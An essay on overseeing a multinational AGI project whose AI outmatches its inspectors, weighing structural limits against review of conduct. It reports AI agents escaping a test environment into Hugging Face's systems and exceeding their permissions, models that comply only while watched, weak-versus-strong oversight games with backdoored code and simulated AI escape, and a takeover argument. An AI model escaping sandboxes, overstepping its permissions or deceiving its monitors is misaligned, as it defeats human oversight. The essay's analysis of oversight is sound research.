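# Structural Limits or Monitoring: How to Check an Organisation That Outmatches Its Overseers

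## Why a body with superhuman AI is hard to oversee

A joint project is a single organisation, run by several governments, that develops the most capable artificial intelligence. None exists yet, but researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed several versions. All of them raise the same problem of oversight, because the project would have AI more capable than the people whose job is to check the project. Those people, whether inspectors, a board, a parliament or a court, are the overseer. An overseer is outmatched when it can no longer judge the organisation's acts independently.

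Suppose the leaders of a joint project want to train a new AI system and let it run much of their research. The inspectors have three weeks to decide whether the plan is safe and whether the founding treaty allows it. The project's present AI drafted most of the plan, designed and ran the safety tests, and prepared the answers to the inspectors' questions. The inspectors are competent and read everything, but the whole safety case depends on an argument that neither they nor the outside experts they call in can fully follow. They can either approve the plan on trust or refuse it without a reason they could defend to the governments that appointed them.

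*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, describes what such inspectors might see if the United States government ran a project alone. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time the computing power used for a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability that the project had listed in advance. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or block each new training run. The design assumes that the board's members are qualified to assess the risk, which the inspectors above are not.

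Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Producing them takes an enormous amount of compute, but the finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the system. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding that private companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help.

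Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at most of the intellectual work that matters to an overseer, including legal reasoning, engineering, computer security and weighing evidence. The literature more often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far more capable than that. Overseers could struggle well before superintelligence, because AI can copy itself while an oversight body may have only a few dozen inspectors. Nobody knows when AI will become superhuman. The 2,778 researchers in a 2023 survey cited in the paper gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts of when AGI will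 arrive have quickly moved earlier in recent years.

Present AI systems already show part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It adds that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, released the document on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, and it cites the cost of its own pause in September as an argument for them, but a company gains little by exaggerating how hard its own products are to monitor.

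### Judging acts, or limiting them in advance

Review of conduct is oversight that judges whether what the organisation did or plans to do is acceptable. A structural limit is a constraint set in advance on what the organisation can do, and it applies without anyone judging each act.

Bank regulation uses both monitoring and structural limits. A bank examiner reads the loan files and judges whether the borrowers will repay, so she needs to know nearly as much about lending as the bankers do. A clerk can check a fixed cap on borrowing (say, no more than thirty units of debt for each unit of the owners' own money) by dividing two numbers from the balance sheet, even if the bankers are very clever. But the cap allows terrible loans as long as the total stays under the limit, and it blocks some good ones. Somebody also still has to make sure that the bank counts its debts honestly.

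Overseers have always known less than the specialists they oversee, and oversight has mostly worked anyway. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a preprint in political theory, uses central banks to explain why. Legislators understand monetary policy less well than central bankers do, but with help from staff economists they can still see whether inflation is on target, follow the testimony of the bank's leaders, and replace those leaders. Rost calls such a gap bounded. The gap becomes radical when the overseer can no longer evaluate the other side well enough to keep these mechanisms working, though Rost draws no sharp line between the two. Here, "capability gap" covers both cases and means the difference in ability between the overseer, with its tools, and the organisation it checks.

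Once an organisation with superhuman AI outmatches its overseer, the checks on it start to fail together because they all depend on the overseer's ability to evaluate, which is known as a correlated failure. A central bank may disclose little of its reasoning, but it remains answerable to a committee and replaceable by politicians, so the other checks still work. An outmatched overseer cannot assess the organisation's published reasons or question its answers, and it has no good way of telling when a sanction is due. Judging the organisation by its results helps only in part, because somebody must decide whether the chosen measures still track what people care about, and the organisation is best placed to know that and to shape the measures.

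Rost's argument is conceptual, and he illustrates it with historical cases rather than measurements. It concerns an AI that itself holds public authority. A joint project would instead have human managers whom a court can summon and a government can dismiss, though this difference matters less if the managers rely on the AI to understand what they sign. Rost also assumes a single superhuman system, and grants that several such systems checking one another might change his results. This leaves room for repairing review, because inspectors with strong AI of their own would face a much smaller gap in ability.

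### Why the first project might end up governing

An ordinary agency that slips past its overseers does limited damage, and the next parliament can repair it. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note of January 2026 from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the stakes are far higher: the first project to build AGI might turn into a de facto world government without anyone having founded one. The argument goes like this:

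1. Assume that alignment is achievable, so that developers can make an AI system behave as they choose. The project must then choose a set of rules, which developers call a constitution or model specification, and align its AGI to them.
2. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, both where the rules are unclear and where someone wants to change them. The board thereby controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
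3. Assume also a large intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and the cycle feeds itself. AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence.
4. Unless other actors step in fast, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.
5. At that point the project determines what happens next. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but only if it chose to.

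Forethought suggests that the project might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It calls this speculative. How powerful the project would become depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it can happen without outside suppliers. Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule out the extreme case for any of these three factors, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

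Rendall and colleagues collect several reasons to doubt step 4 in particular. Sceptics point out that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat an attempt to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, even one that used superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Step 1 is also uncertain, because if alignment fails, the board does not control its own AI. Forethought lists a takeover by misaligned AI as a separate outcome. However, the oversight problem depends on much less than the full argument, since a project could completely outmatch its inspectors without coming near world domination. If the full argument is right, a mistake could, in the worst case, be impossible to correct.

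How hard a project is to restrain from outside also depends on who runs it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more hard power, can watch it and can seize it. A single state's project would not face that check, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts essential to chip-making, until they got access to the weights. A project of several governments would be even harder to restrain from outside, because it would have more hard power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries. Forethought still prefers the joint project, because if one member government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Restraint would then depend mainly on checks inside the project. Forethought says that it holds these views weakly and that they leave out many other considerations.

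### The running example: Intelsat for AGI

Proposals for a joint project differ a good deal. TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, a 2023 opinion article, called for a Multilateral AGI Consortium with exclusive rights to high-risk AI research. Many people speak of a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts behind the phrase and no consistent view of the purpose of such a body. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, Altman told OpenAI staff in the autumn of 2026 that one possible outcome was a merger of the main laboratories, or of their research, into an international consortium that would supply models to the participating nations.

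The philosopher William MacAskill has a more detailed plan, which he calls Intelsat for AGI, and he attached a draft treaty in plain English to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Intelsat was the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that several governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

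The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join. Other countries, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars, could buy in later. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. Members would promise not to train any AI with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without the organisation's approval. Countries outside the project that kept to the same threshold and refrained from attacks would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a commitment that nobody would use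 the AI against their sovereignty. Other countries outside the project would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would direct the project from day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this by arguing that most of the benefit comes from letting the other countries influence a small number of decisions, and that a plan limited to this is easier to agree on. MacAskill adds safeguards, including data centres in several countries with switches that every founder can use, weighted votes, divided model weights, and an interim term after which the members must settle on a permanent arrangement.

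MacAskill describes the plan as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He only tentatively thinks an international project is desirable, and he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power. Forethought published the series as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this line of research. The draft is useful here because it is specific enough for a reader to see where each safeguard might fail.

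Those safeguards are examples of structural limits, and there are four main kinds:

- Spreading compute: the chips and data centres stand in several states, so that no single government controls them all.
- Splitting authority: an act needs a quorum, the number of key-holders or voters whose agreement it requires, for example six of nine.
- Expiry: a sunset clause ends a power or a body on a set date unless its members renew it, and the default on expiry settles what happens if they have not agreed.
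- Rival bodies: several organisations hold comparable AI, so that each can check the others.

Intelsat for AGI relies on the first three and deliberately gives up the fourth, because MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least briefly, that leaves room to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead describes a scenario in which dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, all AI research is public, and states deliberately enter what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

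### Three answers

One answer is to replace review with limits. If inspectors cannot tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one, their approval is no evidence of safety, and it may do harm by reassuring everyone else. Another is to strengthen review, because fixed limits are rigid, powerful parties can evade or amend them, and somebody still has to apply them. A third is to use both, with limits on the few acts that nobody could undo and review for everything else. Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions, whether better tools can keep the capability gap bounded and how much judgement applying a limit requires.

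Limits on AI capability are hard to apply without relying on judgement. OpenAI's statement of November 2026 proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These resemble caps in banking, though a developer would have to show that its model can be monitored to pass the first threshold. OpenAI would place models on the scale using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. It concedes that applying such standards will always take some judgement. MacAskill's draft may also depend on judgement, since an expert committee may have to decide when a system counts as AGI. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece from June 2026, rejects this approach and argues for prohibition on the ground that no technical means of control is in sight.

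Law and practice in 2026 rest mostly on review. Persuasion describes an American executive order that set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord AI companies signed in September leaves audits to their own boards, with no public authority to receive the reports. The inspectorate that Altman told his staff he favours would also work by audits and verification. The clearest exception in these accounts is Washington's use of export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, which restricts who may use a system without judging what each user does with it.

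## How review of conduct works and where it breaks

Review of conduct takes four steps. The overseer obtains the facts about what the organisation did or plans to do, understands them, judges whether the conduct is acceptable, and, if it is not, imposes a consequence such as refusing permission or dismissing a manager. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the power to impose a severe penalty is useless if the overseer never learns what happened. Even a correct judgement has no effect if nobody acts on it.

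The inspectors who had three weeks to decide on the joint project's training run could not get past the understanding step, because the safety case rested on an argument they could not follow. A capability gap can also damage the other steps, some of which can fail even when the gap is small.

### Obtaining and understanding the facts

The evidence about an AI project is in its logs, test results and internal messages, and the organisation running the project decides which of these to keep. A tax inspector has the same problem with a company's books, but she knows what a complete set of books looks like. Someone inspecting research done by superhuman AI may not know which records should exist.

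Test results can also mislead. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, draw on experiments which suggest that a model may comply under one kind of oversight and stop complying when the tools, incentives or monitoring change. If so, inspectors might learn little about the model's everyday work from a clean test result.

Timing is another weakness of review. AI agents pursue complex goals over many steps with little human supervision, and they can do a great deal between inspections. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) analyses the European Union's AI Act and concludes that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools for such systems. It adds that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise that oversight requires.

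An incident in July 2026 showed both problems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate part of what had happened. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) lists the limits on their work. The groups had six days on site, could look only at the attack itself, and had no access to the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI had also failed to preserve about a tenth of the agents' logs. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, and an inspectorate with legal powers could have demanded more. None of these limits resulted from a gap in capability between OpenAI and the investigators.

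Legal powers would have helped less with understanding the logs, which were so long and complicated that the investigators had to use other AI models to read them. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the investigators, said that the AI analyses often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. The investigators therefore had to check these analyses as well as the agents.

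OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before they understood them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one team noticed agents exceeding their permissions about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

### Judging and acting

Suppose the joint project's AI writes fifty safety cases in a year. The inspectors check the first ten line by line and find nothing wrong, so they check the next ten a little faster, and by the fortieth they mostly read the summary. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result calibration debt, a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence justifies relying on it. Good experiences increase reliance quickly, but severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again, and the first one might be irreversible.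 They propose this mechanism but do not measure how common it is. They also warn that an organisation can formally keep human reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to change anything.

Overseers can fail to impose a consequence even when they are able to understand what they see. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, ran a simple business compared with an AI project. It took deposits, mostly from technology companies, and put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost market value when interest rates rose quickly. Because 94% of deposits were uninsured, customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*,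 and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, reviewed its own work within weeks. It concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency" (San Jose Inside, *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank*).

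A second review, by the consultancy Starling Advisory Group, found in preliminary results in September 2026 that Federal Reserve staff knew or should have known about the main vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before the collapse. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling attributed the delay to some staff thinking it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right, and to a lack of clarity about who had the authority to decide.

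Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in an October speech that supervisors had raised 54 formal matters with Silicon Valley Bank from 2019 onwards, and that none dealt with the interest-rate and liquidity risks that destroyed it. An outsider who counted those findings would have thought the bank was closely supervised. In the speech, which The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* covers, she asked for a clear path "from information to judgment and from judgment to action".

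The causes are in dispute. KQED reports that Barr's review also blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision and changes in 2019 that freed all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny. Bowman says that Starling found no such link. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the new findings seemed to "rewrite history", and had earlier objected to Starling's connections with Randal Quarles, the vice chair at the time of those changes. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Starling's phrase "knew or should have known" also does not distinguish between missing a danger and ignoring it. But both reviews found that the supervisors had important information and did too little with it.

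This is a single case, and it is well known because the bank failed. Banks that supervisors quietly steered away from trouble do not get reviews of this kind, so the case cannot show how often supervision works. It does show a failure that greater ability would not have cured, because more skilled examiners would still have been afraid of acting wrongly and unsure who was allowed to act.

A capability gap would make that fear much more damaging. A bank examiner who waits until she is certain may become certain, because she has the books and can read them. Inspectors of superhuman AI would seldom be certain about anything important, so if they refused only when they were sure, they would approve nearly everything.

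### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They take oversight to mean understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. They write about AI companies that hand their research over to AI, but the definition fits any organisation.

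They also distinguish the oversight an organisation achieves from its oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools it has available. Capacity can go unused because oversight costs money or because overseers are negligent. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, had more capacity than they used.

The oversight gap is therefore different from the capability gap. A chess program is far better at chess than any human, but its oversight gap is close to zero because nobody needs to oversee its moves. At Silicon Valley Bank, the capability gap was small and the oversight gap was large.

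According to Chan and colleagues, automating research could widen or narrow the oversight gap. It would widen if AI produced more experiments and code than people could review, if the results became harder to follow, or if companies employed fewer researchers and the remaining ones lost touch with the details. Faster progress would also raise the stakes of each decision. The gap could narrow because AI systems leave much fuller logs than human researchers do, people can monitor them continuously, which human staff would never accept, and AI might take over some of the checking. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes.

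The paper proposes ways to measure these effects but does not yet have the data. One is to review how well past oversight worked, which it describes as the most laborious of its oversight measures for companies to adopt. Such a review would have been revealing at the Federal Reserve.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a related idea, the capability-control gap, which is AI's capability minus society's capacity to control it. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand and produces no number. They also note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because there may have been a comfortable margin to begin with, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

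### Contests between weaker and stronger models

To put numbers on the problem, one can pit a weak overseer against a strong opponent many times and count who wins. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with language models. Scalable oversight means having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They called the overseer the Guard and the system it oversees the Houdini, and had models of different ability play both roles in four games:

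- In Mafia, one player is secretly the mafia (Houdini), and five villagers (the Guards) try to identify it through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source material picks a side. The debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests. The Guard inspects the program and decides whether it looks suspicious.
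- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates events and rules after five rounds on whether the AI got out.

The scoring uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>).

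If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a one in two chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's general Elo from its domain Elo. General Elo represents overall ability and comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that voters will prefer the higher-rated model's answer. Domain Elo measures skill at one particular game. Each model has two domain ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, which the researchers fitted to the results of matches between all pairs of models. The effect of a gap in general Elo on the oversight game depends on how far general ability turns into skill at that game.

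The researchers assume that a model's skill at the game depends on its general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a model is hopeless at the game and small improvements do not help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. At the top, skill levels off, because a perfect player of noughts and crosses gains nothing from being cleverer. The researchers tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings roughly followed the expected shape, with some deviations among the weaker models.

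In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis. Debaters barely improved, which is encouraging because a judge may not need to match their persuasive skill. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdinis more, because abler models produced more faults that worked, though these were no harder to detect than the working faults of weaker models.

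#### Nested oversight

An overseer that cannot manage a very large gap in capability might manage several small ones. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, up to the system people worry about. Every step must succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail.

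Their formula shows when splitting oversight into several steps helps. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, a single step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, but both succeed only 6% of the time, which is worse than the single step. If the game instead favours the Guard, so that it beats a Houdini of equal ability ten times out of eleven, a single step across 400 points succeeds 50% of the time. With two equal steps, both succeed 58% of the time, and with three, all succeed 56% of the time.

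So nesting cannot fix a form of oversight in which the overseer would only break even against an equally able opponent. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and that reward extra ability in the overseer more than in its opponent. For a joint project, this might mean that the project must explain its safety case in terms the inspectors can check, instead of leaving them to find the flaws themselves.

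They then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed in their four games at a general Elo gap of 400, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games a random player almost never wins.

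All four numbers are extrapolations. The 14 models tested had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of only 274 points, and the researchers extended the fitted lines beyond it. They also assumed that skill never levels off and that the links in a chain are independent, although an error in one link might well cause errors in the next. They ran the matches in early 2025, with models that have long since been superseded. The Houdinis were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. The estimates support the claim that oversight can become much less reliable as the gap grows, but they are poor evidence for any particular failure rate at a joint project.

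Even a fairly high success rate may be inadequate if overseers have to succeed many times. Engels and colleagues note that if any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control shrinks exponentially with the number of occasions. If each major approval carries a 10% risk of an irreversible mistake, the chance of making none in seven approvals is 48%. Reducing the number of these approvals would help as much as improving the reviewers.

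#### What games cannot show about institutions

These contests involved no human judges or institutions, and a real inspectorate has advantages that a Guard lacks. It can demand more documents, ask for a second opinion, postpone its decision or interview an employee who has doubts, while a Guard can do only what the rules of the game allow. The organisation being inspected also contains people, some of whom might tell the inspectorate what is going on, and a Houdini has no such colleagues.

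Others count against it. The researchers know who the mafia is and which programs contain a fault, so they can always tell whether the Guard succeeded, but a real overseer may never find out. The Guard's job also ends once it spots the problem. At Silicon Valley Bank, spotting the problem was easier than acting on it, and a real overseer may have to tell a government to stop a project it has spent billions on.

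### When separate checks fail together

The games treat oversight as a single contest, but public institutions usually face several checks at once, so if one fails, the others may still catch the problem. Rost argues that these checks fail together once the overseer is outmatched. The argument relies on the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into three parts. Transparency means outsiders can see what the institution does and why. Answerability means it must justify its decisions to some forum, and sanctions are the consequences if the justification is not good enough.

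The three parts match the steps of review. Transparency gives the overseer the facts, answerability helps it understand and judge them, and sanctions impose consequences. In the earlier central bank example, the other parts still work when one is weak.

If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, transparency would also depend on tools for interpreting its reasoning, and Rost calls the current tools only partial. He regards sanctions as the most workable of the three parts, but they depend on the AI being unable to get round them.

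Accountability is one of six standards in his framework. He argues that two others, legitimacy and non-domination, also depend on the overseer's ability to evaluate. He ties legitimacy to whether citizens can follow the reasons they are given. Non-domination is the idea that people are free only if they can effectively contest the power that someone holds over them. The other three standards are hard to meet for different reasons. They concern whether people can correct or shut down the system, whether its powers stay within their original scope, and whether the wider system survives if this one fails.

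Rost classes the failure of accountability as contingent, meaning that technical progress might repair it, though he adds that the way its parts fail together looks more deeply rooted than the label suggests. He puts only legitimacy and non-domination in his most pessimistic category, failures that need new political theory and not just better institutions.

An obvious objection to Rost's argument is that his standards guarantee the result. They come from democratic theory, which already demands that people be able to understand and contest those who govern them, so an AI defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. Rost replies that his framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability standard, while emergency powers strain the requirement that power be reversible. He also thinks it better to state these commitments openly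 and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI arrangement or with the theory.

The mixed verdicts answer only part of the objection. Rost defines a radical gap by the breakdown of the usual mechanisms, so they stop working under one by definition, and whether a real overseer would face such a gap remains open. The claim that the checks fail together is more substantial, because it depends on what each check needs. It is convincing for answerability but less so for sanctions, because a parliament can cut a budget or dismiss a board without understanding any of the science. It would probably do so after a visible disaster, but without a disaster it would not know that it had a reason to.

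The argument's reach depends on the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people cannot see it because they lack access or the right tools. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It is a simple statistical model that anyone with access could have understood, but its developer claimed trade secrecy. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing in 2016, the court had to settle for written warnings about the program's limits.

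Reasoning is incomprehensible when people have full access to it and still cannot follow it. A diligent reader can follow a 200-page judgment, even if it is exhausting, because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. Rost expects superhuman AI to be incomprehensible, not just opaque. He argues that if its advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot, forcing it to reason in ways people can follow would remove that advantage.

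That seems too quick. Some of the advantage could come from speed or from searching far more possibilities than a human team could, and such results may be much easier to check than to produce. A mathematical proof that took years to find can sometimes be checked in a week. Rost himself says that if the problem turns out to be opacity, technical progress can fix the failure of legitimacy and no new theory is needed. The joint project's inspectors need to know how much of the safety case they could follow with better tools and more than three weeks.

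## Ways to strengthen review

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI and the Federal Reserve had ordinary causes, and more time, legal powers over records and clear authority would have helped. Neither case shows what a well-run review could do against a much more capable organisation, so giving up on review because of these cases would be premature.

Review can also catch dangers that the drafters of fixed limits did not think of. Suppose a joint project stays under its compute cap and within its mandate, while member governments come to rely on its AI for their own intelligence briefings. No limit forbids this, because nobody imagined it. Only people who look at what the project is doing, and are free to object to something new, would raise the alarm. They would also notice when a limit was out of date. If governments closed their inspectorate because the project outmatched it, they would lose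 this ability as well.

None of this proves that review can work across a radical gap. How much the gap matters depends on the available ways to strengthen review, and people proposed or tried several in the autumn of 2026.

### Someone who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control exists only where someone can detect serious trouble, challenge the decision behind it, and stop and reverse the system. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. If an act is irreversible, someone must be able to prevent or constrain it beforehand. An evaluator who can only warn and publish does not have control in this sense.

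They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or stop the AI, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. Their three measures concern institutional control and assume technical control exists.

The first measure is to put a named person in charge of every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, the organisation records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later it adds what happened. The record also covers early decisions, such as which incidents to class as minor. An outside supervisor reads the full record, and the public gets a summary. The supervisor keeps the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff can object safely. If things go badly wrong, a public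 review examines whether the person in charge disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, not whether the result was good, because people judged only by results learn to avoid hard cases. A surgeon, for example, can keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

This would have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where unclear authority contributed to the delay. It would help less with the joint project's training run, because the director who signs the decision may understand the safety case no better than the inspectors do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately. Signing gives the director a reason to demand an explanation she can follow, but it cannot guarantee that one exists.

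The second measure is a supervisor with the power to stop things. An independent team would work inside each laboratory with the access of an employee. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each stage. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short published list:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of compute
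- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment.

All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no laboratory could punish its own supervisors by withholding money. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the model from banking, and they include a case that counts against their proposal. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse. It voiced concerns for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

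*Structural Limits or Monitoring* proposes that supervision begin under a contract, because a law would take longer. It acknowledges that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract or move its work elsewhere if a decision worth years of work was about to be blocked, so supervision would eventually need a statute. For now, its only request is that laboratories publish who holds which powers.

The third measure is to publish two durations for each new generation of AI. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents an independent body set in advance.

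If a joint project builds a new generation every four months and its inspectors need six months for each review, the fourth generation will be ready in month 16, when the inspectors have only just finished reviewing the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog review debt. They do not treat any ratio of development time to review time as safe, because a review's length does not determine its quality. They propose instead that each laboratory publish in advance which evaluations it must complete, and which open questions it must settle or explicitly accept, before it takes the next step.

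The July 2026 incident gives a rough idea of the delays. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers first saw unauthorised traffic about two months before the audit showed what it meant, even though the company had full access to its own systems.

The evidence for the whole scheme is modest. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the recall of faulty cars, but describe them as illustrations, not as evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

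### Why more time may not be enough

Rosenbacke and colleagues separate two threats to human checking. People may not understand the systems they have built, and they may build them faster than anyone can check. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the second a choice, because checking takes time and developers in a race decide not to spend it.

A single company can slow only its own work, and if its rivals carry on, it may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. A joint project with no close rival would be freer to slow down, which is one reason MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly. Its members could give the inspectors six months instead of three weeks, and if they refused, they could not give competition as the reason.

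The gap in understanding is not a choice in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues deliberately call the second clock "time to check" rather than "time to understand". A check ends because someone listed its contents in advance, but understanding may never be complete, so a team can finish its review on time and still be wrong. Six months may be plenty for a safety case that is long and badly explained, but if no human can follow it, the extra time gives the inspectors a better record of what they do not understand.

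They can still use that record. A completion rule could block the next step until every result is explained, and the inspectors could enforce it without explaining the results themselves. But the project would often produce results that nobody could explain, so the members would have to accept long delays or start granting exceptions.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is inadequate because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The Hugging Face attack happened well before a final version of the model existed.

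On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

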